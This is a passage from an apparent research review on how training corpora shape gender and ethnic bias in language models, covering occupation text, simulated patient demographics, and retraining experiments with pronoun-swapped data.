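| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
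| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +18.2 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Cleaning was the only one of the 22 sectors in which the base model wrote about a larger share of women than the corpus did. The model did not exaggerate every majority. Judging by its scores, personal care fell from about 58% women in Dolma to about 52% in the model's text. The model mostly shifted the balance towards men in general, which increased the imbalance in most occupations because most already had a male majority.

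The shift does not occur in every model from the institute. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 overrepresents women, compared with employment statistics, in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked.

### Two instruction-tuned versions

The Allen Institute made OLMo 7B SFT by training the base model on example answers from the Tulu 2 dataset. It then trained that version on preferences between answers, from the UltraFeedback dataset, to make OLMo 7B Instruct. Women's share of the output rose at each step, and in the Instruct version's output women were the majority in most occupations.

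The ranking of occupations by women's share changed less than the share itself. Women's share rose most in science and engineering and least in repair and construction, which remained mostly male. Thaler and colleagues found that the correlation with Dolma fell from strong to moderate or low. They concluded that instruction tuning had reduced the underrepresentation of women without removing the division into men's and women's jobs.

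The average stereotype score was 0.21 for the SFT version and 0.25 for both Instruct and Dolma, although the corpus mostly favoured men and Instruct mostly favoured women. Someone who saw only the averages might think that Instruct had reproduced the corpus's bias.

The cause of the change is uncertain. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the tuning data introduced more women, but they did not analyze that data in depth, so their results do not show whether women were in the majority in Tulu 2 or UltraFeedback. The prompts may also have contributed. The base model continued a sentence about "the plumber", while the tuned versions often had to describe a specific person, which encourages them to invent a character with a name and a gender. However, both tuned versions received the same requests, so different prompts cannot explain the rise of almost 17 points in women's share between them.

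### Whose gender the words describe

A gender word in the same sentence as an occupation may refer to someone else. "She called the plumber" counts as a mention of a female plumber, and "The nurse helped him" counts as a mention of a male nurse. Such errors pull the measured gender balance of every occupation towards the overall balance of gender words in the corpus.

Suppose that 90% of the nurses in a corpus are women, but that only 70% of the gender words near "nurse" refer to the nurse. The rest refer to patients, doctors and relatives, and 35% of those are female, which is the share of "she" among uses of "he" and "she" in Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The count would then show

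0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 73.5% women.

Under the same assumptions, the count would show 14% women among plumbers when the true figure is 5%. The stereotype score would fall from 0.40 to 0.24 for nurses and from 0.45 to 0.36 for plumbers.

When a model continues "On a typical day, the plumber", its pronouns probably refer to the plumber more often than those in the corpus do. This error would then affect its output less, and its average score would be higher than the corpus's even if it had copied the corpus's treatment of plumbers exactly. This could explain part of the rise from 0.25 to 0.35, but not why women's share fell in personal care, where reducing the error should have raised it.

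The rule of discarding texts that mention both men and women could explain a general shift towards men. Texts about women seem to mention men more often than texts about men mention women, and links between Wikipedia biographies show the same pattern. The rule would therefore remove more texts about women. Longer texts are also more likely to be removed, since they have more chances to mention both.

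Suppose that half of all workers in some texts are women. A sentence about a woman has a 5% chance of containing a male word, and a sentence about a man has a 1% chance of containing a female word. After texts with both male and female words are discarded, women make up 49% of the workers in one-sentence texts but only 40% in ten-sentence texts (0.95¹⁰ is 0.60, and 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90). Thaler and colleagues looked for co-occurrences within sentences in Dolma but classified whole responses from the model. If they applied the discarding rule to both, the rule alone could have produced a fall as large as the one they found. The rates in this example are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. Comparing the responses with passages of the same length from the corpus would show whether the difference in length caused the fall.

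### Amplification and matching contexts

A further objection comes from a study of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images from the web. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in generated images of 62 occupations with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split. On almost the same measure, the increase for OLMo 7B was 10 points.

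Most of the increase came from comparing prompts that did not mention gender, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", with training captions, more than half of which did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions did not state a gender. The program's own images of engineers also showed women 10% of the time, matching the training images whose captions resembled its prompt.

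| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.35 |

Seshadri and colleagues then used the original captions as prompts, and the difference fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because many captions stated a gender. For captions that did not, the difference was 2.05 points.

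The same problem probably affects the comparison with Dolma. A sentence about "a female engineer" or "the first woman to work as an engineer" adds to the count of women, but the base model's prompts contain only "the engineer". A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would continue such a prompt as the corpus continues sentences that have not yet mentioned a gender, and women's share is probably lower in those sentences. A fairer comparison would use only them. The size of the correction could differ greatly between images and text, so the 0.35 might still include some true amplification. The rise from 0.25 is safer to read as an upper estimate of that amplification.

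### Speech translation and the speaker's voice

OLMo 7B had little information besides the occupation when it chose a gender. Other models have better evidence. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) examined models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. An Italian translation of "I have become a student" must use "diventata" for a woman or "diventato" for a man. The English words do not show which is correct, but the speaker's voice may help.

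The programs were trained on a single public dataset, so Conti and colleagues could count how often each form of a word appeared in it. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of uses, depending on the language. The researchers then checked whether the more accurate type of program, a Transformer, chose each word's more common form.

| Language | Feminine choices | Of these, masculine form more common in training | Masculine choices | Of these, masculine form more common in training |
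|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 197 | 87.8% | 243 | 90.9% |
| French | 152 | 85.5% | 203 | 92.1% |
| Italian | 152 | 92.1% | 205 | 93.7% |

When the program chose a feminine form, that form was therefore nearly always the rarer one. The percentages for feminine and masculine choices are also similar, so knowing which form was more common in training barely helps predict the choice.

The speaker's voice predicts the program's choice of gender much better. The program used the right form for 77% to 81% of the words referring to female speakers and 91% to 94% of those referring to male speakers. When Conti and colleagues hid the 1% to 20% of sound features that seemed most important, the choice of gender reversed in 37% to 47% of cases. These features often coincided with the word "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice when spoken.

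To see what the program had learned independently of the voice, the researchers removed the audio information. The average probability of the masculine form was then 74% to 81%, higher than its share of the training data. The masculine "diventato", for example, had a 57% share in training but a probability of 85% without the audio. With one speaker's audio, the program gave the feminine "diventata" a probability of 99%. The program had learned a masculine default from the corpus, and although a clear enough voice could override it, the remaining errors still mostly affected women.

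The second type of program, a Conformer, made less use of the voice and was right for only 39% to 50% of the words referring to women. Yet without the audio, its masculine preference was 63% to 64%, lower than in the training data. A model can therefore have a weaker masculine default than its corpus and still be less accurate for women if it fails to use the evidence that would correct it.

These results do not contradict those for OLMo 7B. Conti and colleagues compared individual words with their counts only when the program had the speaker's audio. For tests without audio, they reported only the average strength of the masculine preference, so their results don't show whether it was strongest for the words with the most lopsided counts. Their counts also include every use of a word form. "Diventato" can describe a masculine noun as well as a man, so its frequency is only a rough measure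 of how often the speakers in the data were men.

### Sentences without gendered associations

If a model's preference came only from gender associations in the corpus, the preference should disappear in sentences without those associations. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this on 28 models, including OLMo 7B, in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* Using the Pile, a large public corpus, they subtracted each word's PMI with "he" from its PMI with "she". They then had ChatGPT write sentences around words with a difference close to zero, and removed every sentence that contained a strongly gendered word.

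One pair of sentences was "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model passed on a pair if neither sentence was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models passed on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. Larger models did no better, and removing duplicate texts from the training data had no consistent effect.

Belem and colleagues expected a model that had learned its corpus to show no preference on these sentences, but their filter does not guarantee that. If the corpus contains more uses of "he" than "she", a neutral word still appears near "he" more often. In the same way, most of the invented physicists were men even though the PMI between "woman" and "physicist" was zero. In Wikipedia and BookCorpus, "he" appears 1.83 times as often as "she", though the ratio in the Pile may be different. A model that reproduced the 1.83 ratio would fail on every sentence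 without having any stereotype about the words in it.

This explains a preference for "he", but several models preferred "she". On sentences of about five words, OLMo 7B favoured the female version more often than the male one, by 48 percentage points. On two older sets of sentences about occupations, which the researchers filtered in the same way, the same model favoured the male version by 67 and 72 points. The shift towards men in its text about occupations is therefore not a general preference for "he".

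Job titles themselves may make a model favour male pronouns. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, had an older model, GPT-2 XL, complete sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" with "him" or "her". On average, the model gave "her" 48% of the probability, and 60% when "someone" replaced the job title.

Word counts may also be too simple for this test, because a phrase can appear mostly with one pronoun even when each of its words is neutral, and a model can learn that association. Belem and colleagues searched the sentences and found no obvious hidden associations. Six people who checked samples of the sentences judged 97% of them neutral on average. But people's judgments do not show how often a phrase occurs with each pronoun, and OLMo 7B learned from Dolma, not from the Pile. Explaining its preference for "she" in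 short sentences would require counting whole phrases in Dolma.

### Correlation and cause

The base model's output cannot have influenced the counts in Dolma, because the corpus came first, but the correlation has other possible explanations. The number of female words near "nurse" correlates with other features of the corpus, such as the first names of nurses, descriptions of their work and statements about who becomes a nurse, and the model may have learned from any of these.

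Other large English corpora probably also associate nurses with women and plumbers with men, so the output of a model trained on almost any of them would probably correlate highly with Dolma counts. OLMo 7B's output might also correlate almost as well with counts from a corpus it was not trained on. Comparing that correlation with the one for Dolma would show how much of the Dolma correlation is specific to the model's own training text.

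Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) describes one that introduced biases into the data in a controlled way. Different types of model responded differently, and some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately. The amount of bias in a model therefore does not depend only on the amount in its training text. For occupations, the corresponding experiment would be to swap the pronouns in part of the corpus, train the model on the altered text and measure how much the pronouns it generates change.

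## Which patients a model imagines for a disease

A minority group can be rare in a corpus overall and still appear very often beside one disease. If writers mention Asian patients mainly in connection with hepatitis B, a model may learn to expect an Asian patient for that disease and for hardly any other. Choosing a reference share is also harder for diseases than for occupations, because many diseases are more common in some groups. An even split would often be wrong, and the better standard is a group's share of the patients with that disease.

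### Counting diseases in the Pile

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared the text of the Pile, the predictions of language models and real disease rates in the United States. They listed terms for 89 diseases, six ethnic groups and three genders, then counted how often a group term appeared near a disease term, within windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens. The window size did not change which group appeared most often.

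The count includes the word "white" whether it describes a patient or a blood cell. Chen and colleagues tried a program that identifies how a word is used, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

Terms for White people were the most frequent ethnic terms for 87 of the 89 diseases, usually followed by terms for Black people. Male terms were the most frequent gender terms for 59 diseases. Consistent official figures by group existed for only 15 diseases, and Indigenous people had the highest rate for ten of them. In the Pile, terms for Indigenous people were the rarest or second rarest among the five ethnic groups for all 15.

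Part of this contrast arises because the official figures are cases per 10,000 members of a group, while the Pile figures are raw counts, which also depend on the group's size. Indigenous people make up less than 1% of the US population, so a corpus that described every patient once would still mention them least. For a fairer comparison, the table multiplies each group's diabetes rate by its share of the population, as given in *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024).

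| Group | Cases per 10,000 people | Estimated share of patients | Share of mentions in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 1,310 | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 25% | 9% |
| Asian | 1,140 | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 2% | 5% |

Chen and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1 and unrelated ones about 0. For diabetes, the Pile's ranking scores −0.8 against the rates but 0.6 against the estimated numbers of patients. These estimates are rough because the official rates adjust for age, and some groups are older than others. Even so, the Pile clearly mentions Black people too often and Hispanic people too rarely alongside diabetes.

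The counts also vary little from one disease to another. Black terms make up between 25% and 37% of the ethnic mentions for each of the 15 diseases. Their share is 29% for hypertension and 34% for heart attacks, even though Black Americans have the highest rate of hypertension of the five groups and a lower rate of heart attacks than white Americans.

### Predictions of models trained on the Pile

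To measure a model's associations, Chen and colleagues wrote ten templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They inserted each group in turn and averaged the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into word probabilities. The group with the highest average ranked first. They tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile.

The models usually ranked Black or white people first, but their top group for a particular disease often differed from the Pile's. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both the models and the Pile. This may reveal little about diseases, since a rare phrase tends to get a low score in any sentence. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, whereas in the Pile, Indigenous people were second to last for 86 of the 89 diseases.

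For gender, the models' rankings were closer to the Pile's, although larger models matched the Pile less closely. Michaelov and colleagues likewise found that larger models followed simple word counts less closely. The results in *Cross-Care* support only a weak link between the corpus and the models, although its introduction describes them as aligned.

The models' rankings had a tau near zero against the real rates at every model size. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in medical facts. But the template says which group patients "usually" belong to, and for most diseases in the United States the accurate answer is white, because white people are the largest group. A model that completed the template accurately could therefore still score badly against the rates.

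The rankings from Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with an undisclosed training corpus, are harder to defend. The model ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases, although Asian Americans had the lowest rate of the five groups for 11 of them. It also ranked women above men for every disease. Men and women are about equally numerous, so disease rates are a fair standard for which sex should rank first. By that standard, the order of the sexes was correct for 11 of the 15 diseases in the Pile and for six in Llama 3's rankings.

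If the same group ranks first and the same group ranks last for every disease, this suggests that the model scores certain words higher in these sentences whatever the disease. Subtracting each word's score in a sentence that names no disease would remove much of this effect, much as PMI corrects for common words. The rankings also changed with the language of the template. Models in the Qwen 1.5 family favoured Asian people in Chinese and English but Black people in Spanish and French, and consistent beliefs about American patients could not produce that difference.

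### The patients GPT-4 wrote about

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to how people use a chatbot. They asked GPT-4 to write short patient descriptions, like those used to teach medical students, for each of 18 diseases. They ran ten prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 patients per disease. The prompts required demographic details, which the researchers compared with US figures from the medical literature.

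For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the 1,000 imagined patients were Black, 835 were women and 810 were both. Black Americans do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but they are about 12% of the population. To make up 97% of real patients, they would need a rate more than 200 times everyone else's. With a rate ten times as high, they would make up only 58%.

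In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported the real share of women among patients with three of the diseases and repeated the test for two of them on OLMo 7B Instruct.

| Disease | Women among US patients | GPT-4 | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 96% | 94% |
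| Rheumatoid arthritis | 66% | 97% | not tested |

GPT-4 generated about 38 women for every man when describing patients with rheumatoid arthritis, although the real ratio is about two to one. For diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it generated more men than women. It generally underrepresented Asian and Hispanic patients, but overrepresented them for hepatitis B and tuberculosis. A medical course that used such cases could therefore include almost no patients from a minority group in most lessons, but mostly patients from that group in the lessons on one infection.

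Changing the prompts did not solve the problem. Mentioning Canada or Norway increased the number of white patients for most diseases, but Black patients were still overrepresented among sarcoidosis patients and Asian patients among hepatitis B patients. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group had little effect. Asking it to avoid bias made women and Black people overrepresented across all the diseases.

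Similar associations affected diagnosis. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat, and the expert's diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every white patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the remaining men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

### Looking for the cause in the text

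OpenAI has not released GPT-4's corpus, so any link between these patients and its training text is an inference. For indirect evidence, Hansen and colleagues counted mentions of the same 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model. Only 8% of the mentions had an ethnic term within a 100-word window, while 43% had a gender term. Of the ethnic terms, 46% referred to Black people and 38% to white people, the reverse of the order in the Pile. The two studies used different corpora and lists of terms, so neither study's percentages firmly measure how people write about disease.

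RedPajama overrepresented Black people, compared with their share of real patients, for every disease except hepatitis B. GPT-4 overrepresented them even more, especially for hypertension, lupus and sarcoidosis. This pattern is consistent with the model amplifying a skew in the text.

Other results do not match the word counts in RedPajama. GPT-4 wrote about too many Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although Hispanic terms were too rare near that disease in RedPajama. Female terms were too rare near rheumatoid arthritis, yet nearly all of GPT-4's patients were women. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model might learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or connect a group with a disease through a third subject such as poverty. The counts could also be misleading, because "he" near "arthritis" may refer to a doctor. Counting only the patients in case reports and examination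 questions would more closely match what GPT-4 had to write.

OLMo 7B Instruct has an open training corpus, but Ahsan and colleagues did not count diseases in it. They also found too many Black patients among the generated sarcoidosis cases and too many Asian patients among the hepatitis B cases. The excess of women could also come from post-training, which had raised women's share in this model's text about occupations to 27 percentage points above their share in the corpus.

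In their main experiment, they located part of the association inside the model. They copied the internal activity for the word "prostate", from a prompt about prostate cancer, into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". In 25 of 26 sentences where the model had continued with a female pronoun, it switched to a male one. The model's internal activity for a disease name can therefore change the gender it gives a person in text that isn't about medicine.

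Experiments that vary training data show that it affects medical bias. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared how readily models trained on different corpora prescribed opioids to different groups. Models trained on health texts overprescribed to American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed to the elderly. Models trained on general web text showed a different pattern.

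### Tests of newer models

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-4 test on two models that write out their reasoning before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They specified that the patients were in the United States and counted an error as serious if a group's share differed from the real share by more than 20 percentage points.

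| Measure | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases with a serious error for an ethnic group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases with a serious error for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so small differences may reflect the prompts. The larger excess of Black patients is more striking. In a sample of 20 answers, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described diseases as "more prevalent in" certain groups but included no percentages. Such reasoning could turn a moderate difference in risk into a rule for choosing the patient.

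Telling models to use the real proportions has not been enough either. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) gave that instruction to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also told them to avoid stereotypes. For all ten diseases tested, the ethnic mix of each model's patients still differed significantly from the real one. The task is hard because a model that writes one patient per request, without seeing the others, can match a distribution only by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

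Some associations are stigmatising as well as exaggerated. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that 88% of the patients with cocaine abuse imagined by the smaller of two Gemma 2 models were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%. They also identified a feature, a recurring pattern of activity inside the model, that responded to "African American" and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Switching it off lowered the share to 46%. Strengthening it made the model much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, but the model's written explanations never mentioned race.

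More recent models still make such associations when they are given a patient and asked for a disease. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three of them to diagnose a chest X-ray but attached no image. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 answers each for a Black man and a Black woman aged 32. Its most common answer for a white man of that age was a collapsed lung. Claude Opus 4.7 named sarcoidosis in 43 answers for the young Black man and 13 for the young Black woman, and declined to diagnose any of the other patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost every time.

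Vohra notes that biased training text and accurate knowledge of who gets a disease could both shift the diagnosis in this direction. But accurate knowledge alone does not explain the size of the shift. Sarcoidosis is uncommon, so the share of young Black patients who have it must be well below 77%, even if most patients with sarcoidosis were Black.

Which groups a model favours also depends on the country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared patients invented by Chinese models with Chinese health statistics and found that too many were male, Han or highly educated. In one model's hypertension cases, 79% of the patients were men, against 42% in the national data. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* examined 250 British patients invented by GPT-3.5. A program that guesses ethnicity from names classified none of them as Black or Asian, though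 these groups make up about 13% of the population. The program may have missed some Black or Asian patients because it took their names for white British ones.

### True and exaggerated differences

If women make up 76% of the multiple sclerosis patients a model describes, the model reproduces a real difference, and correcting the share to 50% would introduce an error. A model that raises the share to 96% exaggerates the difference. Researchers need reliable patient data to distinguish these cases, but Chen and colleagues could find consistent figures for only a sixth of the diseases they studied. Real differences are not always biological, because poverty, housing and access to care also affect who falls ill. A model that learns only the percentages may present the effects of these social factors as inherited traits.

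A skew can also arise when authors mention some patients' ethnicity more often than others'. Hansen and colleagues describe a "white default", in which readers assume a person is white unless told otherwise. If 40% of the patients with a disease are Black and 60% are white, but authors state the ethnicity of 60% of the Black patients and only 15% of the white ones, then Black people make up 24 of every 33 patients whose ethnicity appears in the text, or 73%. A model asked for a patient's ethnicity would then learn the wrong proportion even if every author were accurate. The captions that mentioned gender more often for female mechanics had the same effect.

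This mechanism should matter less for sex, which authors mention much more often than ethnicity, so it better explains the excess of Black patients than the near absence of men with rheumatoid arthritis. Testing it would require comparing published case reports with the patients' records and calculating how often authors omitted each group's ethnicity.

The way a model selects its words could exaggerate the skew. Zack and colleagues used a common setting that makes likely words slightly more likely, and would turn a 73% probability into 80%. However, they found similar results across a range of settings, including one that leaves the probabilities unchanged, so GPT-4's own probabilities must already have been skewed.

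Docking and colleagues raise another possibility, that models describe a typical patient instead of a representative one. A doctor asked for a textbook case of sarcoidosis might describe a Black woman every time and still know the real percentages. Asking a model for the percentages, or for 100 patients at once, would help show whether it has the percentages wrong or defaults to the typical case. Either would be a problem for someone who generates thousands of patients to teach students or train another program. The problem is also hard to notice in a single case. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated mental-health responses from four models and found that the individual profiles were convincing but together did not resemble any real population.

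Hansen and colleagues argue that no single demographic mix of imagined patients is ideal, and that matching population shares could erase small groups. Pacific Islanders make up 0.19% of the US population, so 1,000 teaching cases in proportion to the population would include about two. A teacher might reasonably include more, while a hospital forecasting demand would need the real shares. Ahsan and Wallace want a model to be able to use ethnicity in diagnosis where it is medically relevant, but to rely on the patient's own history when asked to find evidence in it.

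## Retraining models on altered text

The strongest evidence that training text causes a bias comes from changing the text, retraining the model and measuring the bias again. Dixon and colleagues did this with a small toxicity classifier by adding harmless passages containing words such as "gay" to its training data. The same test is far more expensive for a language model. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* removed 30% of a corpus and trained a model from scratch on the rest, which few research groups can afford.

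Influence functions are formulas that estimate how a model would differ if its developers had left out a given training example. They require no retraining, so they take less computation. Brunet and colleagues (2019), cited in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), used them to trace bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, to particular documents. For large models, the estimates need further approximations. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) reports that influence functions sometimes find relevant documents no better than a keyword search does. The *Pythia* and *Rewriting History* teams instead repeated only part of a model's training on altered text, so that they could observe the effect directly.

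### Swapping pronouns at the end of training

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their developers trained models of every size on each of two versions of the Pile, a text dataset. Models trained on the same version got the same text in the same order. The developers saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the unfinished model, for each one. A researcher can go back to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next and resume training.

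Biderman and colleagues replaced the masculine pronouns in the last 7% of the training text (21 billion tokens) with feminine ones, then resumed training from the start of that portion. They did this for four sizes of model (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried swapping the pronouns in the last 21%.

They then gave the models two tests. One was WinoBias, from 2018, which consists of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. The researchers asked each model whether "him" or "her" could replace one of the occupations. In a sentence where a mover asks a librarian about some books, "her" is the stereotyped answer for the librarian. A model that always gives the stereotyped answer scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

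CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. Biderman and colleagues used only the pairs about gender, and took them from a revised version because other researchers had questioned the validity of the original.

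The swap reduced bias on both tests at all four sizes. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. On CrowS-Pairs, the score fell most for the larger models. The swap barely affected how well the models predicted the last word of a passage, so they had not simply become worse at English.

Before the swap, larger models were less biased on WinoBias but more biased on CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models did better on WinoBias because they learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, and worse on CrowS-Pairs because they learn biases more strongly. Since greater capacity can explain opposite results, neither result is good evidence that capacity is the cause. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the models' bias was changing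 or the test was unreliable.

Because the swap went in only one direction, it made "her" more common everywhere. A model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 on WinoBias if half of the test's occupations are stereotypically female. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a general preference for "her" rather than a change in what the model associates with movers or librarians. But such a preference would not push the score below 0.5, so the largest model's associations had probably changed too.

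That change is surprisingly large. Suppose that 95% of the pronouns near "mechanic" are masculine. Replacing the masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training raises the overall feminine share from 5% to about 12%. A model that gave equal weight to all its training text would still assign "him" a much higher probability. The reversal in the largest model suggests that the most recent text has more influence than its share of the corpus would imply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pronouns in the text can change a model's bias, but it does not measure how much of the original bias came from them.

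### Swapping pronouns near particular professions

Nadkarni and colleagues made a much narrower change. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They began with test questions on which the model was biased, looked for training documents that might have caused the bias, altered those documents and repeated the part of training that used them.

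The questions came from 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences. One pair consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". The researchers asked the model which profession the pronoun referred to, and the correct answer here is the developer for both pronouns. They kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and wrongly with the other one, so that the pronoun's gender alone had changed the answer. At the chosen points in training, this left 173 pairs (22%) for the smaller model and 47 (6%) for the larger one.

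They then took the text each model had trained on just before that point and searched it for documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs. For professions that were mostly male according to US employment statistics, they changed every masculine pronoun in the document to a feminine one. In a separate experiment, they did the reverse for mostly female professions. They used a program that analyses grammar to choose between forms such as "her" and "hers". The researchers did not check whether a pronoun referred to the worker or to someone else.

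| Professions | Model | Biased pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 1 billion | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Mostly men | 7 billion | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Mostly women | 1 billion | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Mostly women | 7 billion | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

For the smaller model, the altered stretch ran from training step 5,500 to step 6,000 and contained about a billion tokens. The researchers changed six or seven million of them in each experiment. The stretch was 8% of what the model had read by then, but about 0.03% of the four trillion tokens in its full pretraining.

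Nadkarni and colleagues trained three times on each altered stretch of text and also repeated the training on the original text. They needed these repeats because even identical text produced slightly different models, which they attribute to how the work is divided among chips. The choice of questions could also distort the results, because a model that has just shown a bias on a set of pairs will, by chance, stop showing it on some of them when the training is repeated, even on unchanged text. Comparing the altered runs with reruns on the original text allows for this.

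Swapping the pronouns narrowed the gap between the model's accuracy with stereotyped pronouns and its accuracy with the others, at both model sizes and for both groups of professions. A general preference for "she" cannot easily explain this, because the question supplied the pronoun and the model chose the profession. However, the gap can also narrow if the model gets worse at linking "he" to a mechanic, and the swap had removed masculine pronouns from every document mentioning the profession in that stretch of training.

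The smaller model was more biased and improved more, whereas among the Pythia models the larger ones had changed most on CrowS-Pairs. But Nadkarni and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because they retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for 150, and they changed a larger share of its documents.

They also warn that co-occurrence is not the only cause of the behaviour they studied. They count a feature of the text as a cause if changing it measurably changes the model, even if other causes remain. In their experiments on facts, they replaced documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", and did the same for other facts that the model had just learned. The model's accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a program that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they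 replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17% to 44% of the documents.

The pronoun swap also left other clues to a worker's gender unchanged, such as first names and the word "husband". Earlier text could have contributed too, so the experiment probably underestimates the total effect of gender associations in the corpus. It covers only the beginning of pretraining, and the effect on a finished model could differ.

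### Balancing a whole corpus

Counterfactual data augmentation balances a corpus by adding a gender-reversed copy of each sentence that contains a gendered word. Park, Shin and Fung used it on their abuse classifier. In the invented corpus with 310 women and 1,690 men in physics, it would produce 2,000 women and 2,000 men. This would correct both the shortage of women and any stereotype.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) applied the method to a model's entire training text. This was feasible because BabyLMs are small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Training one took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. The corpus includes speech addressed to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Male terms made up 2.07% of it and female terms 1.03%.

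The reversed copies made the corpus about 59% larger. Since repetition alone might affect a model, Trhlik and colleagues trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences added instead. They measured bias by averaging the scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a test in which the model compares a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped word in the same sentence.

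The model trained on the balanced corpus was slower to learn some aspects of language but nearly caught up with the original. The original model's bias grew steadily during training, but the balanced model's did not. The control model lost as much performance as the balanced model, but its bias fell only slightly, so balancing the genders accounts for most of the reduction in bias. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the training on the balanced corpus with four random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting values and other chance elements.

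Trhlik and colleagues reduced bias more than they had with the reversed copies, and got slightly better performance, by having a language model rewrite the corpus with references to gender and ethnicity changed at random. They credit the greater variety of the rewritten sentences and the wider range of groups. The two tests may also have favoured this method, because they cover ethnicity as well as gender, and the reversed copies had changed only gender.

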